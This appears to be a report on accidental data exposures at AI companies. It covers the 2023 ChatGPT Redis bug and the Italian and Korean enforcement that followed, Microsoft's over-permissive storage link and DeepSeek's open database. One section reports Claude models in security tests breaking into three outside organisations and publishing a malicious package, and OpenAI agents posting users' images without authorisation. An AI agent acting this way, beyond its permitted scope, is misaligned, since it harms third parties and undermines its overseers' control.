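# Accidental data exposures at AI companies: how they are judged and what they show about security

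## What counts as an accidental exposure, and what an AI lab has to lose

An accidental data exposure happens when an organisation, through its own mistake rather than an attack, makes sensitive material accessible to people who should not have it. In March 2023 a software bug at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed some customers the names, addresses and partial card details of other customers, according to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, left draft material about an unreleased model on a system that anyone could query, according to Nolan's *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026).

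People call both of these incidents leaks, but readers need more specific terms to judge how worried to be or what the company should do next. The OpenAI bug put private individuals at some risk of fraud. The Anthropic drafts revealed the company's plans, and Anthropic stressed that they involved no customer data.

### Accidents, break-ins and leaks on purpose

In an accidental exposure, no barrier protects the material, or the system itself gives it to the wrong person. An intrusion involves someone deliberately getting past a barrier, as when a thief tries lists of stolen passwords on a bank's login page until some of them work. A deliberate leak involves an insider who had permission to see the material and chose to take it out, such as an employee who copies business data for private use.

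The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, separates outside attacks, deliberate copying by employees and accidental transmissions in its set of worked cases, *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021). Outside attacks have their own chapter, while the other two share a chapter on human risk inside the organisation. That grouping suits a company deciding what training and checks it needs. Intent probably matters more when judging the damage afterwards, since an employee who took data on purpose usually means to use it.

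AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, have made it harder to decide what counts as an accidental exposure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 2026 Claude models reached the real internet during security tests and broke into the systems of three organisations. For those organisations, this was an intrusion regardless of what the testers intended.

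A case from September 2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents posted links to 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded, without the company's knowledge, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026). Nobody broke in, and no employee decided to publish anything. The result for users is much the same as if an engineer had set a folder to public, so it seems fair to count this as an accidental exposure. But the remedy is different, because the company has to restrict what its agents can post as well as who can open its folders.

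EU law uses the term "personal data breach", which EDPB's *Personal data breaches* defines as a security incident leading to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it. The term can cover both a break-in and a misdirected email, but not the leak of a confidential product plan that contains no personal data.

### What an AI company holds

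Like any online business, an AI company keeps personal data such as names, email addresses and billing details. The EDPB's list of possible harms to people whose data is exposed includes identity theft, fraud, discrimination and loss of control over their own information. An AI company also holds data on people who never signed up. In findings published by OIPC BC, the privacy commissioner's office of British Columbia, Canadian privacy regulators reported that OpenAI builds its models using personal information from public websites, licensed sources and users' own exchanges with ChatGPT. Public websites supply the vast majority of the training data.

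Chatbot conversations deserve their own category because people type things into them that no sign-up form would ask for. Thousands of Claude conversations turned up in Google searches in July 2026, and they included cryptocurrency keys and medical records (Staunstrup, 2026, *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*). An exposure can also harm people other than the user, since a doctor may paste in a patient's notes, or an employee a client's contract. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, an AI service. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information (Tech Times UK, 2026, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats*) and business documents (Abdullahi, 2026, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*).

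Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a computer system accepts as proof of permission. The harm from exposing them depends on what they open. When an accidental exposure leads to an intrusion, it is usually through credentials. In one of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed, for example, the model got into a company's systems partly by reading credentials from a debugging page that the company had left exposed.

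Exposed source code mostly harms the company. Competitors can see how a product works, and attackers can search the code for flaws. The code may also reveal research. RAND, a US research organisation, studied how labs might protect their "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that drive AI progress. It concluded that these are hard to contain because they are spread over code, documents, messages and people's expertise. Almost any exposed folder might therefore contain some of a lab's methods, though probably not all of them.

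Exposing product plans does the least damage of the cases here. Rivals learn something early and the company loses control of its announcement, but the plans would have become public at launch anyway.

The sensitivity of safety and security documents is harder to judge. A description of how a safeguard works, or a list of unfixed flaws, could help a stranger get round the protection and harm the public or another company. Yet labs choose to publish a good deal of this material. After its July 2026 disclosure, Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of one of the attacks and held back the others to protect the organisations affected. An outsider can therefore learn very little about how sensitive a safety document is from its title.

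### Why model weights are a special case

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes them as encoding the core intelligence of an AI. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company, which then has no account to suspend and no record of what the user asks.

A lab's safeguards are also less effective on a copied model. Anthropic distinguishes between the safety training a model receives and the classifiers and monitoring that the company runs alongside it to catch misuse. Someone running a copied model can leave out the classifiers and monitoring. The safety training is copied with the weights, but Semafor's *Anthropic says Claude AI model hacked three companies* reports that bad actors can easily strip the protections against hacking from models whose weights are public. There is no obvious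 reason why this would be harder with weights that leaked by accident.

A company also cannot recall a copy of a model's weights. It can make an exposed password useless by replacing it, but a copy of the weights will run exactly as before even if the company withdraws the model from its own service or releases a better one. The company may not even know that a copy exists, because copying leaves the original file unchanged. SecurityWeek makes this point about theft, and it applies equally to a file left open.

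Leaked weights are unusual because the copy is a working product and the people harmed may have no connection with the company. The leak also can't be undone, but that is true of leaked medical records too. RAND points out that a lab can at least keep weights in one place and guard them there, which it cannot do with know-how.

### Five questions to ask of any exposure

The same five questions apply to a customer database and to a draft blog post:

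1. What became reachable?
2. Who could reach it?
3. For how long?
4. Did anyone?
5. Can the company undo it?

Exposed data can be open to anyone from one wrong customer to everybody on the internet. Often it is open to a group in between, such as anyone with a particular link, or anyone who knows how to send the right request to a server. The need for that knowledge protects data less than it used to. As Nolan points out, AI coding tools can now do the crawling and spot patterns in file names, so a curious person needs much less skill. Encryption is better protection, because a stranger who copies encrypted files without the key cannot read them unless somebody later breaks the cipher.

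The exposure window is the time between material becoming reachable and the company closing access. Companies generally know when the window ended, but it is harder to establish when it began. OpenAI gave a nine-hour window for its 2023 bug, then added that a few misdirected emails might have gone out earlier, though it had not confirmed any. A short window is not necessarily safe. In another of Anthropic's three incidents, a Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for roughly an hour. In that time, fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, some of them automated scanners that install any new package.

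Blocking access is only the first step in undoing an exposure. The company can also replace credentials, ask search engines to drop pages and ask a known recipient to delete a file, but it has no control over what an unknown visitor copied.

### "No evidence of access"

Companies most like to answer the question of whether anyone accessed the material, and their wording on it needs the closest reading. "We found no evidence of access" sounds like "we have evidence that there was no access," but a company that kept no records could truthfully say the first. To say the second, it needs logs of who requested what and when, covering the whole period of exposure and every route by which the material could have left.

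The consultation draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Data Breach Notification* (2021) includes a case that shows what evidence a company needs to claim that no data was taken. Attackers encrypt a small manufacturer's files and demand a ransom. The manufacturer has logs of all data leaving the company, and investigators use them, with help from an outside security firm, to determine "with certainty" that nothing left during the attack. Even so, the EDPB tells companies to consider the risk that data left without a trace in the logs. It also recommends copying all logs to a central server, possibly with signatures or cryptographic time stamps, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on data breach notification examples* notes. These precautions make it harder for an intruder to erase the record.

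The more reliably a company's logs record visits, the more reassuring it is to find no visit in them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a stranger opened an exposed folder. If the logs would have recorded 95 in 100 such visits, finding none lowers that chance to about 5%. If they would have recorded only 10 in 100, the chance only falls to about 47%.

Accidental exposures are especially hard to trace in logs because the access looks normal. On an open system, a stranger's request looks like anyone else's. When a bug mixes up users, the log may show that a legitimate customer opened the correct page, but not that the page contained someone else's details. OpenAI had to correlate several data sources to work out whom its bug had affected, and it later improved its logging to detect such mix-ups as they happened.

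The weaker claim is common. *You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) analysed 161 notices that companies sent to US consumers in the first half of 2018. In 14% the company wrote that it had no evidence that anyone had compromised the data, and in 40% that it had no evidence of misuse. Only 64% gave a date or period for the breach, which recipients need to work out the exposure window. Few of these incidents were pure accidents, and the sample predates the chatbot companies, so the figures show only how companies in general write such notices. Zou and colleagues accept that the statements may be accurate, but object that a lack of evidence does not show an absence of harm or rule out later misuse.

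News coverage can also confuse finding no evidence of access with knowing that no access occurred. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a security problem with an outside developer tool. Abraham (2026), in *OpenAI identifies security issue involving third-party tool*, correctly reported that the company had found no evidence of access to user data, but the story's headline attributed to OpenAI the claim that user data "was not accessed".

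In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, its models broke into three organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed. Until then, either could have said in good faith that it had no evidence of an intrusion. Anthropic found the break-ins only because it had kept transcripts of the tests and reviewed 141,006 runs.

When an exposure becomes public because an outsider reported it, at least one outsider has reached the data, and it is unclear how many others did. Tech Times UK reported that nobody had confirmed malicious access to the 302.ai files, but Cybernews had accessed them.

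### How exposures happen

The causes are mostly dull, and a few of them recur.

Some systems make everything public by default. Anthropic's website ran on a content management system, software that stores and publishes a site's pages and files, and every upload was public unless somebody marked it private. Anthropic attributed the exposure to human error, which is accurate but incomplete. With that default, staff had to remember an extra step every time they uploaded something private, and over enough uploads somebody will forget. Defaults were still a problem in November 2026, when Fadilpašić (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount*, blamed them for the exposure of confidential data through a coding tool from Musk's AI company.

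Permissions can also be broader than the job requires. An engineer who wants to share one folder might create a link that opens the whole storage account, or issue a key that never expires. The sharing works, so nobody has a reason to check the permissions again. The same kind of mistake caused Anthropic's test incidents. A misconfiguration left the test machines with internet access they did not need, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner realised.

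Companies also ship files by accident. Developers keep debugging files that link the compressed code users receive to the readable original, and if a release includes one, anyone can read the source code. Nolan recounts that Apple did this in late 2025 with its redesigned App Store website. Withdrawing the file prevents new downloads, but people who already downloaded it still have their copies.

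Software bugs that mix up users differ from other accidental exposures because they can happen even when every setting is correct. A busy service keeps recently used data in a fast temporary store, and if answers are matched to the wrong requests, one customer receives what another asked for. In OpenAI's case, the flaw was in an open-source library, code that outside volunteers maintain and many companies use. It did little damage until OpenAI made a seemingly unrelated change to its own server.

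## ChatGPT, March 2023: users' details shown to strangers

OpenAI introduced a server change at 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March 2023, and for the next nine hours ChatGPT sometimes showed one customer's details to another. The incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a technical account of the fault on 24 March and regulators in Italy and South Korea later investigated.

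### How one user received another's data

OpenAI kept copies of user information in Redis, a program that holds data in a computer's memory, so that its server did not have to query the main database for every request. The server connected to Redis through an open-source library called redis-py, which keeps a pool of open connections because opening a new one for every lookup would waste time. Each request takes a connection from the pool and returns it after use.

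A connection behaves like two queues. The server puts a question into the incoming queue and takes the answer from the outgoing queue. This works as long as no request ends before the server has collected its answer.

The bug appeared when the server cancelled a request between those two steps. The question had already been sent, so an answer came back, but nothing collected it. The connection went back into the pool with that answer waiting. Because the connection delivered answers strictly in order, the next request to use it could receive the old answer instead of its own.

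Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type, so the server reported an error and the user had to try again. Sometimes, though, it was the type that the new request expected. The server then treated it as valid, and a subscriber who asked for their account details could receive a stranger's instead.

The change at 1 a.m. caused a spike in cancelled requests. Each cancellation could leave an answer behind, so a rare fault became common enough for people to notice.

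OpenAI could have caught the error, even though it did not write the faulty code. After the incident, it added a check that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. This check works no matter what causes a mix-up, and it would probably have stopped this one.

OpenAI also sent a patch to the volunteers and staff who maintain the library. According to the engineering blog selfboot (2023), the repair took several attempts. Other companies that used the same library may therefore have stayed at risk for longer than OpenAI implied when it announced a fix.

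Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, gave a different explanation in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed its investigation. It blamed the way OpenAI's systems distributed traffic, saying that errors in a few lines of code duplicated some pairs of prompts and replies and sent them to other users' queues. But later in the same decision it called the incident a bug in an open-source library. OpenAI's version is more likely because it is more detailed and the South Korean regulator reached the same conclusion after its own technical analysis.

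### What strangers could see

The bug showed some users the titles of another active user's conversations in their own sidebar. If both people were active around the same time, the first message of a new conversation may also have been visible. This information appeared only inside other users' accounts, whereas the shared conversations that later turned up in search engines were open to anyone.

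The payment data belonged to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, which OpenAI had launched only seven weeks earlier. It could reach a stranger in two ways:

- OpenAI's system sent some subscription confirmation emails to the wrong people. These contained another user's card type and the last four digits of the card number.
- A subscriber who clicked "My account" and then "Manage my subscription" might see another active subscriber's first and last name, email address, payment address, card type, last four digits and expiry date.

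Full card numbers did not appear in either place.

OpenAI said the bug may have exposed the payment data of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during the nine hours, so the share of all subscribers was smaller. Its post did not give a worldwide total. National figures of 440 people in Italy and 687 in South Korea came out later through the regulators.

Those figures count people whose details a stranger could have seen. OpenAI believed that the number whose details somebody did see was "extremely low", because another subscriber had to open a misdirected email or visit the account page at the wrong moment. This estimate comes from the company responsible, but the mechanism partly supports it, because a stranger could not choose whose details to receive and could only have tried to collect many records by repeatedly reloading the page.

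The server mixed up users from 1 a.m. to 10 a.m. Pacific time. According to the Garante, a user reported the problem to OpenAI at 7:50 a.m., almost seven hours after it began and about two hours before it ended.

### When the company has to tell someone

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has two thresholds for reporting a personal data breach. Under Article 33, a company must notify the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Laws outside data protection use other tests.

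The company must notify the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, which can be long after the breach began. A company that misses the deadline still has to report the breach and explain the delay. There is no fixed number of hours for telling the people affected, but the company must avoid undue delay.

Three days is a short time to understand a fault like this one. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because chat titles had leaked, and found only "upon deeper investigation" that payment data had leaked too. It notified the Irish data protection authority on 23 March, and the Garante accepted that this was within 72 hours. The next day, OpenAI emailed everyone whose payment data might have leaked.

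When the Garante opened its case against OpenAI, it treated that email to users as an admission that the risk was high, because a company has to notify users only when the risk is high. OpenAI replied that it had judged the risk to be low and had emailed users voluntarily. In its final decision, the Garante recorded OpenAI's assessment without disputing it and found no violation of Article 34.

OpenAI had the stronger argument. If regulators treat a voluntary warning as a confession, lawyers will advise companies to warn users only when the law requires it, and users will be worse off. The Garante also did not need to treat the email as a confession, since the duty to notify the authority applies well below the level of high risk.

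The harder question was which authority to notify. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it is established, even when the data concerns people in many countries. OpenAI had no such establishment in March 2023. Eight days after the bug, the EDPB finalised its guidance on breach notification, *Guidelines 09/2022* (2023), following a consultation specifically about companies with no base in the European Economic Area.

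### Scoring the breach

"Risk" and "high risk" are vague enough that two careful people can disagree about which applies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, worked with experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities on a method for scoring the severity of a breach. *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013) is a working document that predates the GDPR, and it warns against drawing legal consequences from the scores. The method is useful mainly because it makes assessors state each judgment separately.

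The formula is SE = DPC × EI + CB.

SE is the severity of the breach for the people affected. DPC, the data processing context, is a score from 1 to 4. The assessor starts with 1 for simple data such as names and contact details, 2 for behavioural data such as location or habits, 3 for financial data and 4 for sensitive data such as health or political views. Context can then move the score up or down. A list of customers' names and phone numbers scores 1 if it comes from a supermarket, but 3 if it comes from a pharmacy that specialises in products for diabetics, because anyone reading it can guess the customers' state of health. If a breach involves several types of data, the assessor uses the highest score.

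EI, the ease of identification, measures how easily somebody could tell whose data it is. Its value can be 0.25 (negligible), 0.5, 0.75 or 1 (maximum). EI multiplies DPC, so data that nobody can link to a person counts for only a quarter of its DPC score.

CB, the circumstances of the breach, can only add to the score. Loss of confidentiality adds 0 if there is no evidence that anyone misused the data, 0.25 if the data went to a known set of recipients and 0.5 if the number of recipients is unknown. Altered data and lost data can each add up to 0.5 in the same way. Malicious intent adds another 0.5, but a software bug counts as non-malicious.

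A score below 2 is low, meaning at most a few inconveniences. Scores from 2 up to 3 are medium, meaning significant inconveniences that people can overcome with some difficulty. Scores from 3 up to 4 are high, meaning serious consequences such as stolen funds or a lost job. Scores of 4 or more are very high, meaning the harm may be irreversible.

Two of the three inputs are fairly easy to settle for the payment page. EI is 1 because a full name with an email address and a postal address identifies most people. CB adds 0.25 because the exposure almost exactly matches one of ENISA's examples, in which customers of an online service could get into other customers' accounts.

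DPC is the input on which assessors could reasonably disagree. In another of ENISA's examples, an online shop leaks some card information, but not enough to make a payment, and the score is 2. The standard score for financial data is 3, and a cautious assessor might keep it here because the page combined a partial card number and expiry date with the owner's name, email and postal address. That is about what a fraudster needs to write a convincing message pretending to be from the owner's bank.

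The conversations need their own rows. ENISA gives a DPC of 4 to personal messages that may reveal a person's health or sex life, and some ChatGPT conversations do. The ease of identification depends on whether the chats appeared with identifying details, which is disputed. OpenAI said that users saw titles and perhaps a first message, and did not mention names. The Garante wrote that other users could see the chats together with the owners' registration details.

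| Data, and how to read it | DPC | EI | CB | SE | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment page, scored like ENISA's partial-card example | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | Medium |
| Payment page, standard score for financial data | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 3.25 | High |
| Revealing chat without a name | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | Low |
| Revealing chat with the owner's details | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 4.25 | Very high |

So a single judgment about DPC moves the payment data from the medium band to the high band. This is partly because each of the middle bands is one point wide, so when EI is 1, one step on DPC usually moves the result into the next band. Small changes in the circumstances matter less. If an assessor treated the recipients as unknown, they would add 0.5 instead of 0.25, and both payment scores would stay in their bands.

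Medium seems the better rating for the payment page, because ENISA's partial-card example closely matches the leaked data, which nobody could use to spend money. That rating fits OpenAI's decision to notify an authority while maintaining that the law did not oblige it to tell users. A score of 3.25 would make that position harder to defend, although ENISA let the authorities decide which score should trigger a warning to individuals.

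The result for the chats ranges from low to very high, depending on whether a name was attached. OpenAI's account is probably right, because the Garante was confused about the cause. But a message without a name can still identify its author if they pasted in a CV or described their job, which would raise EI. No single score can cover everyone affected by a chatbot leak, because the sensitivity depends on what each person typed.

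The formula does not include the number of people affected, but an assessor adds a flag if it exceeds 100, as it does with the 440 Italians. The Garante, by contrast, considered 440 a small number and a reason for leniency.

### Italy's fine

The Garante learned of the incident from the press and began an investigation that soon went far beyond the bug. On 30 March 2023, ten days after the incident, it issued an emergency order restricting OpenAI's use of personal data from people in Italy. Its stated concerns were that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training models on it, produced inaccurate statements about individuals and did not check users' ages. On 11 April it suspended the order on nine conditions, including an age check and a public information campaign.

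The Garante returned to the notification question in its final decision of 2 November 2024. OpenAI argued that it had notified the Irish authority because it was about to open an Irish subsidiary, and that it had assumed in good faith that the authority would tell its counterparts in other countries. Its notice included a breakdown by country, with the Italian figure. The Garante rejected this argument because OpenAI formed the Irish company only on 24 March, the day after it sent the notice, and because an establishment must in any case be a real and lasting operation, not just a registered company.

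According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's commentary *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), the Italian regulator, the Garante, held that OpenAI had to notify the authority in every European country where the bug had affected someone. That included the Garante itself, because 440 Italians were affected.

This is a heavy demand, since a company with users across Europe might have to notify every country's authority within three days. The demand arises because a company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority to pass the news on to the others.

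The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in total, which it divided as follows:

- €9 million for the violations on legal basis, transparency and age checks, which it treated as linked
- €5.68 million for failing to run the information campaign as ordered
- €320,000 for failing to notify the Garante of the breach

The breach therefore accounted for about 2% of the fine. The part imposed for an information campaign that the Garante had not approved was almost eighteen times as large. The Garante rated the seriousness of the failure to notify as low, citing the small number of Italians affected, the ordinary nature of the data, OpenAI's quick and effective repair, and the fact that OpenAI had given some notice of the breach.

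In its reasoning, the Garante found a violation of Article 33, on notification, but the order at the end listed Article 32, which requires adequate security, and left out Article 33. This looks like a slip, but it could mislead anybody who reads only the order. The Garante never explained why OpenAI's security before the incident might have been inadequate, and it calculated no fine for inadequate security.

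### The Court of Rome annuls the decision

OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the payment on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision.

The judge accepted OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction, and did not examine the others, including one about the duty to notify under Article 33. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI should have told the Garante about the bug.

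The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its establishment in the EU, which made Ireland the lead authority. The argument was about the effect of this change, because the GDPR does not explain what should happen to a case that another country's authority has already opened.

Both sides relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under the opinion, if a company sets up in the EU while a case is pending, the authority handling the case should transfer it to the new lead authority. The Garante argued that this applied only to ongoing violations. In its view, the failure to notify was complete on 23 March 2023, when the 72 hours ran out, so Italy could still punish it. The Garante had already sent Ireland the part of the case about inaccurate answers, which it regarded as continuing.

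The judge disagreed, noting that the EDPB had written that such questions "mainly" concern continuing violations, which implies that they can concern others. If jurisdiction depended on whether a violation was complete, a court would have to study the substance of a case before it knew who could hear it, and several authorities might each handle part of the same case. Other national authorities with open cases against OpenAI had already handed them to Ireland. The judge held that jurisdiction depended on whether the Garante had made its final decision before the Irish authority took over, and it had not.

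The court held that Italy was entitled to open the case in January 2024 but should have transferred it three weeks later. That is compatible with the Garante's claim that OpenAI owed it a notice in March 2023, because the judgment concerns who may impose a penalty now, and the duty to notify arose when no lead authority existed.

The Garante has since replaced the decision on its website with a notice that it has "temporarily" removed the text because of the judgment. The word "temporarily" suggests that the regulator does not regard the annulment as final. The Irish authority had sent OpenAI questions about the incident on 13 April 2023 and received answers two weeks later. Under the court's reasoning, only the Irish authority can now decide the Italian complaints.

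### South Korea's fine

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) acted much more quickly. It opened an investigation on its own initiative in March 2023, prompted by OpenAI's public notice and media reports, according to The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*. On 26 July it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, or $2,829 at the exchange rate used in The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users* (2023).

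That headline is misleading about the reason for the fine. The PIPC fined OpenAI for failing to report the breach, which Korean law then required within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Personal Information Protection Commission ruling in an investigation into OpenAI compliance*. On the exposure itself, Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI* (2023) reports that the regulator found insufficient grounds to conclude that OpenAI had neglected its duty to protect the data.

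The PIPC also found several of the problems for which the Garante would later fine OpenAI millions of euros. OpenAI had no privacy policy in Korean, did not obtain consent properly and let 13-year-olds sign up without a guardian's permission, which Korean law required for children under 14. The PIPC issued recommendations on these problems and promised to monitor the company. OpenAI had said it was new to serving a global public and had agreed to comply by mid-September 2023, when an amended law would take effect.

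The PIPC can impose much larger fines. In May 2024 it fined Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messaging app, 15.1 billion won over a leak of about 65,000 users' data. The Korea Times' *Kakao fined record $11 mil* (2024) called it the highest penalty ever for a domestic firm. Per person affected, the fine was about 44 times OpenAI's. The difference is that the regulator blamed Kakao's lax protection for the leak.

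In a later case, the PIPC imposed both kinds of penalty on the retailer GS Retail. It fined the company 12.836 billion won after attackers got into its systems, and added a separate fine of 3 million won. GS Retail had also failed to report a further leak, of 1,599 people's data, within 72 hours. The smaller fine was probably for reporting late, because it is very close to OpenAI's.

### What the two cases show about enforcement

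Both regulators penalised OpenAI for failing to notify them, and neither calculated a fine for the bug itself. Yet within four days the company had told the public, its users and the Irish authority. The fines are therefore poor evidence about OpenAI's security in March 2023. The Korean regulator's favourable finding is better evidence, because the PIPC examined OpenAI's safeguards. However, that finding concerned only one bug, and OpenAI can fairly be criticised for not checking that the data returned belonged to the user requesting it, even if the law did not require such a check.

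The amounts were also too small to influence a company of this size. Italy's €320,000 was about 0.03% of OpenAI's 2023 revenue, and South Korea's fine was roughly $4 per affected Korean user. A company deciding whether to report a doubtful case would worry more about bad publicity or about what else a regulator might find, as in Italy, where a nine-hour bug led to an investigation of how OpenAI trained its models.

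The Rome judgment creates a further difficulty for exposures of this kind. An accidental exposure may last a few hours while the case about it lasts years, and a foreign company can open a European office in the meantime. In the court's view, the case then moves to the country of that office. This makes sense because the company gets one regulator and two countries cannot punish it for the same thing. The transfer also does not excuse the violation. But the new authority takes over an old case about a fault that the company fixed long ago, and it may reasonably have more urgent work. Other courts may disagree, since this was a first-instance judgment on a question that the court itself called new.

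The Garante's emergency order of 30 March 2023 had a faster effect. Within a month, OpenAI reported that it had published a fuller privacy notice, given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check. The court noted that the GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures in urgent cases, even against a company whose lead authority is in another country. None of the Garante's nine conditions dealt with the bug, which OpenAI had already fixed.

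## Microsoft, DeepSeek and xAI: storage, databases and keys left open

The ChatGPT bug gave strangers whichever record was next in the queue, and OpenAI stopped it after nine hours. Outside researchers have found AI companies making simpler mistakes that let strangers choose what to look at and usually come back the next day. Microsoft published a link that gave access to far more than it should have, DeepSeek put a database online without a password, and two people left keys to xAI's models in public code.

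### Microsoft's storage link

In 2020 Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with instructions to download the model files from a web address on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The address should have opened only those files, but it opened the entire storage account, which also held 38 terabytes of private data, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* by the cloud security firm Wiz. Wiz found the link in June 2023 while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage.

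The address contained a shared access signature, or SAS token. Access to a private Azure account normally requires the account key, which works like a master password. A SAS token lets the owner share data without handing over that key. The owner chooses what the token covers (one file, one container of files or the whole account), what it permits (anything from reading to full control) and when it expires. The owner's browser then signs these choices with the account key and produces a long web address that gives this access to anyone who has it.

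Microsoft's researchers had chosen the most permissive settings for the token, which gave full control of the whole account until October 2051. The account still looked private, and an administrator checking it would not have noticed the token, because tokens are signed in the browser and Azure keeps no list of them.

The private data included backups of two employees' computers. Wiz found that the backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

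The researchers first published the link on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended it by thirty years, presumably because the downloads had stopped working. An expiry date can limit the damage from this kind of mistake, but only if the person renewing the link checks what it opens. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023 and Microsoft disabled the token two days later, so the link had worked for almost three years. The private files may have been open for less time, since neither company said when the backups were added to the account.

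### Two descriptions of the same exposure

Microsoft (2023) confirmed how the exposure happened but described it in much calmer terms. The company wrote that the incident exposed no customer data, put no other internal services at risk and required no action from customers. It said the exposed material was specific to two former employees and their workstations.

The two accounts hardly contradict each other, because Wiz described what a stranger could have read or changed, while Microsoft described what its customers had lost. A customer deciding whether to change a password needs Microsoft's account, but judging how serious the mistake was requires Wiz's, since Microsoft left out most of what could have gone wrong.

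Microsoft did not mention the passwords and keys in the backups. They may have stopped working by then, since both employees had left and companies normally close the accounts of people who leave. That would explain how Microsoft could rule out a risk to its other services, but it did not give its reasons.

It also did not mention that the link let people change files. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have replaced one with a malicious copy for other researchers to download. Those researchers might not have been Microsoft customers. Wiz reported no sign of such an attack, and Microsoft did not say whether it had checked the files.

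Neither company said whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link. Microsoft may have been unable to find out. Azure records individual visits through SAS tokens only if the owner turns on logging for that account, which costs extra. By default it keeps summary figures for up to 93 days, less than a tenth of the time the link worked.

Microsoft itself disclosed that its scanner had already found this link, but that the company had mistaken the result for a false alarm. This is arguably more worrying than the original mistake, because a company of Microsoft's size has to expect that some researcher will eventually share too much, and it ran the scanner to catch such cases. Microsoft said it had fixed the fault in its scanner. It also widened a separate check that it supplies to GitHub. That check had looked only for links to especially sensitive files, but it now flags any SAS token with excessive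 permissions or an expiry date too far in the future.

Microsoft and Wiz disagreed about whether the product itself was at fault. Microsoft maintained that SAS tokens had no security flaw and that users have to create and handle them properly. It recommends that they expire within an hour. Wiz argued that tokens of this type are unsafe for sharing files outside a company because nobody can keep track of them. Wiz sells monitoring tools, but it has the better argument. The token worked as configured, but a product that lets a researcher create an untraceable master key lasting thirty years makes this kind of accident likely. Azure already had a safer type of token that expires after seven days at most.

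### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best at a much lower cost. Wiz then checked how well DeepSeek had protected the systems that anyone on the internet could reach, and reported that it found an open database within minutes.

Finding the database took little skill. Wiz listed about 30 web addresses belonging to DeepSeek, most of which led to harmless pages such as the chatbot and its documentation. It then checked for unusual open ports. A port is a numbered entrance to a server, and websites normally use 80 and 443. Two of the addresses also had ports 8123 and 9000 open, which led to ClickHouse, a database program often used to store logs. ClickHouse has a web page where visitors can type commands, and DeepSeek had not set a password.

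Wiz listed the tables in the database and found one with more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January 2025. The entries included users' chats in plain text, details of DeepSeek's internal services, and keys to its API, the interface through which other programs use its models.

One exchange with a chatbot can produce several log entries, and other entries may record only server activity, so a million entries does not mean a million conversations or users. Wiz did not estimate how many people the exposure affected.

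The length of the exposure is also uncertain. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz published its findings on Wednesday 29 January, so the log Wiz had seen covered about three weeks at most. But the database may not have become reachable on the date of the first log entry. DeepSeek may have opened it later, or opened it earlier and deleted older entries. Wiz wrote that DeepSeek secured the database promptly after hearing about the exposure, but it did not say how many hours this took.

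As in the Microsoft case, an outsider could do more than read the data. DeepSeek's database accepted any command, and Wiz thought that, depending on the configuration, someone could have used it to copy passwords and other files from the server, though Wiz did not try this. An outsider could perhaps also have altered the logs, which would make it harder for DeepSeek to show that nobody had accessed the database.

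DeepSeek's exposure involved far less data than Microsoft's but was probably worse for the public, because it revealed what users had typed rather than employees' files and messages. It happened when large numbers of people were trying the service for the first time, and they could not have known about the database or done anything to protect themselves.

Putting a password on the database would have protected the chats from new visitors, but any API keys an earlier visitor had copied would still have worked. Wiz did not report whether DeepSeek replaced the keys.

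### Two keys to xAI's models

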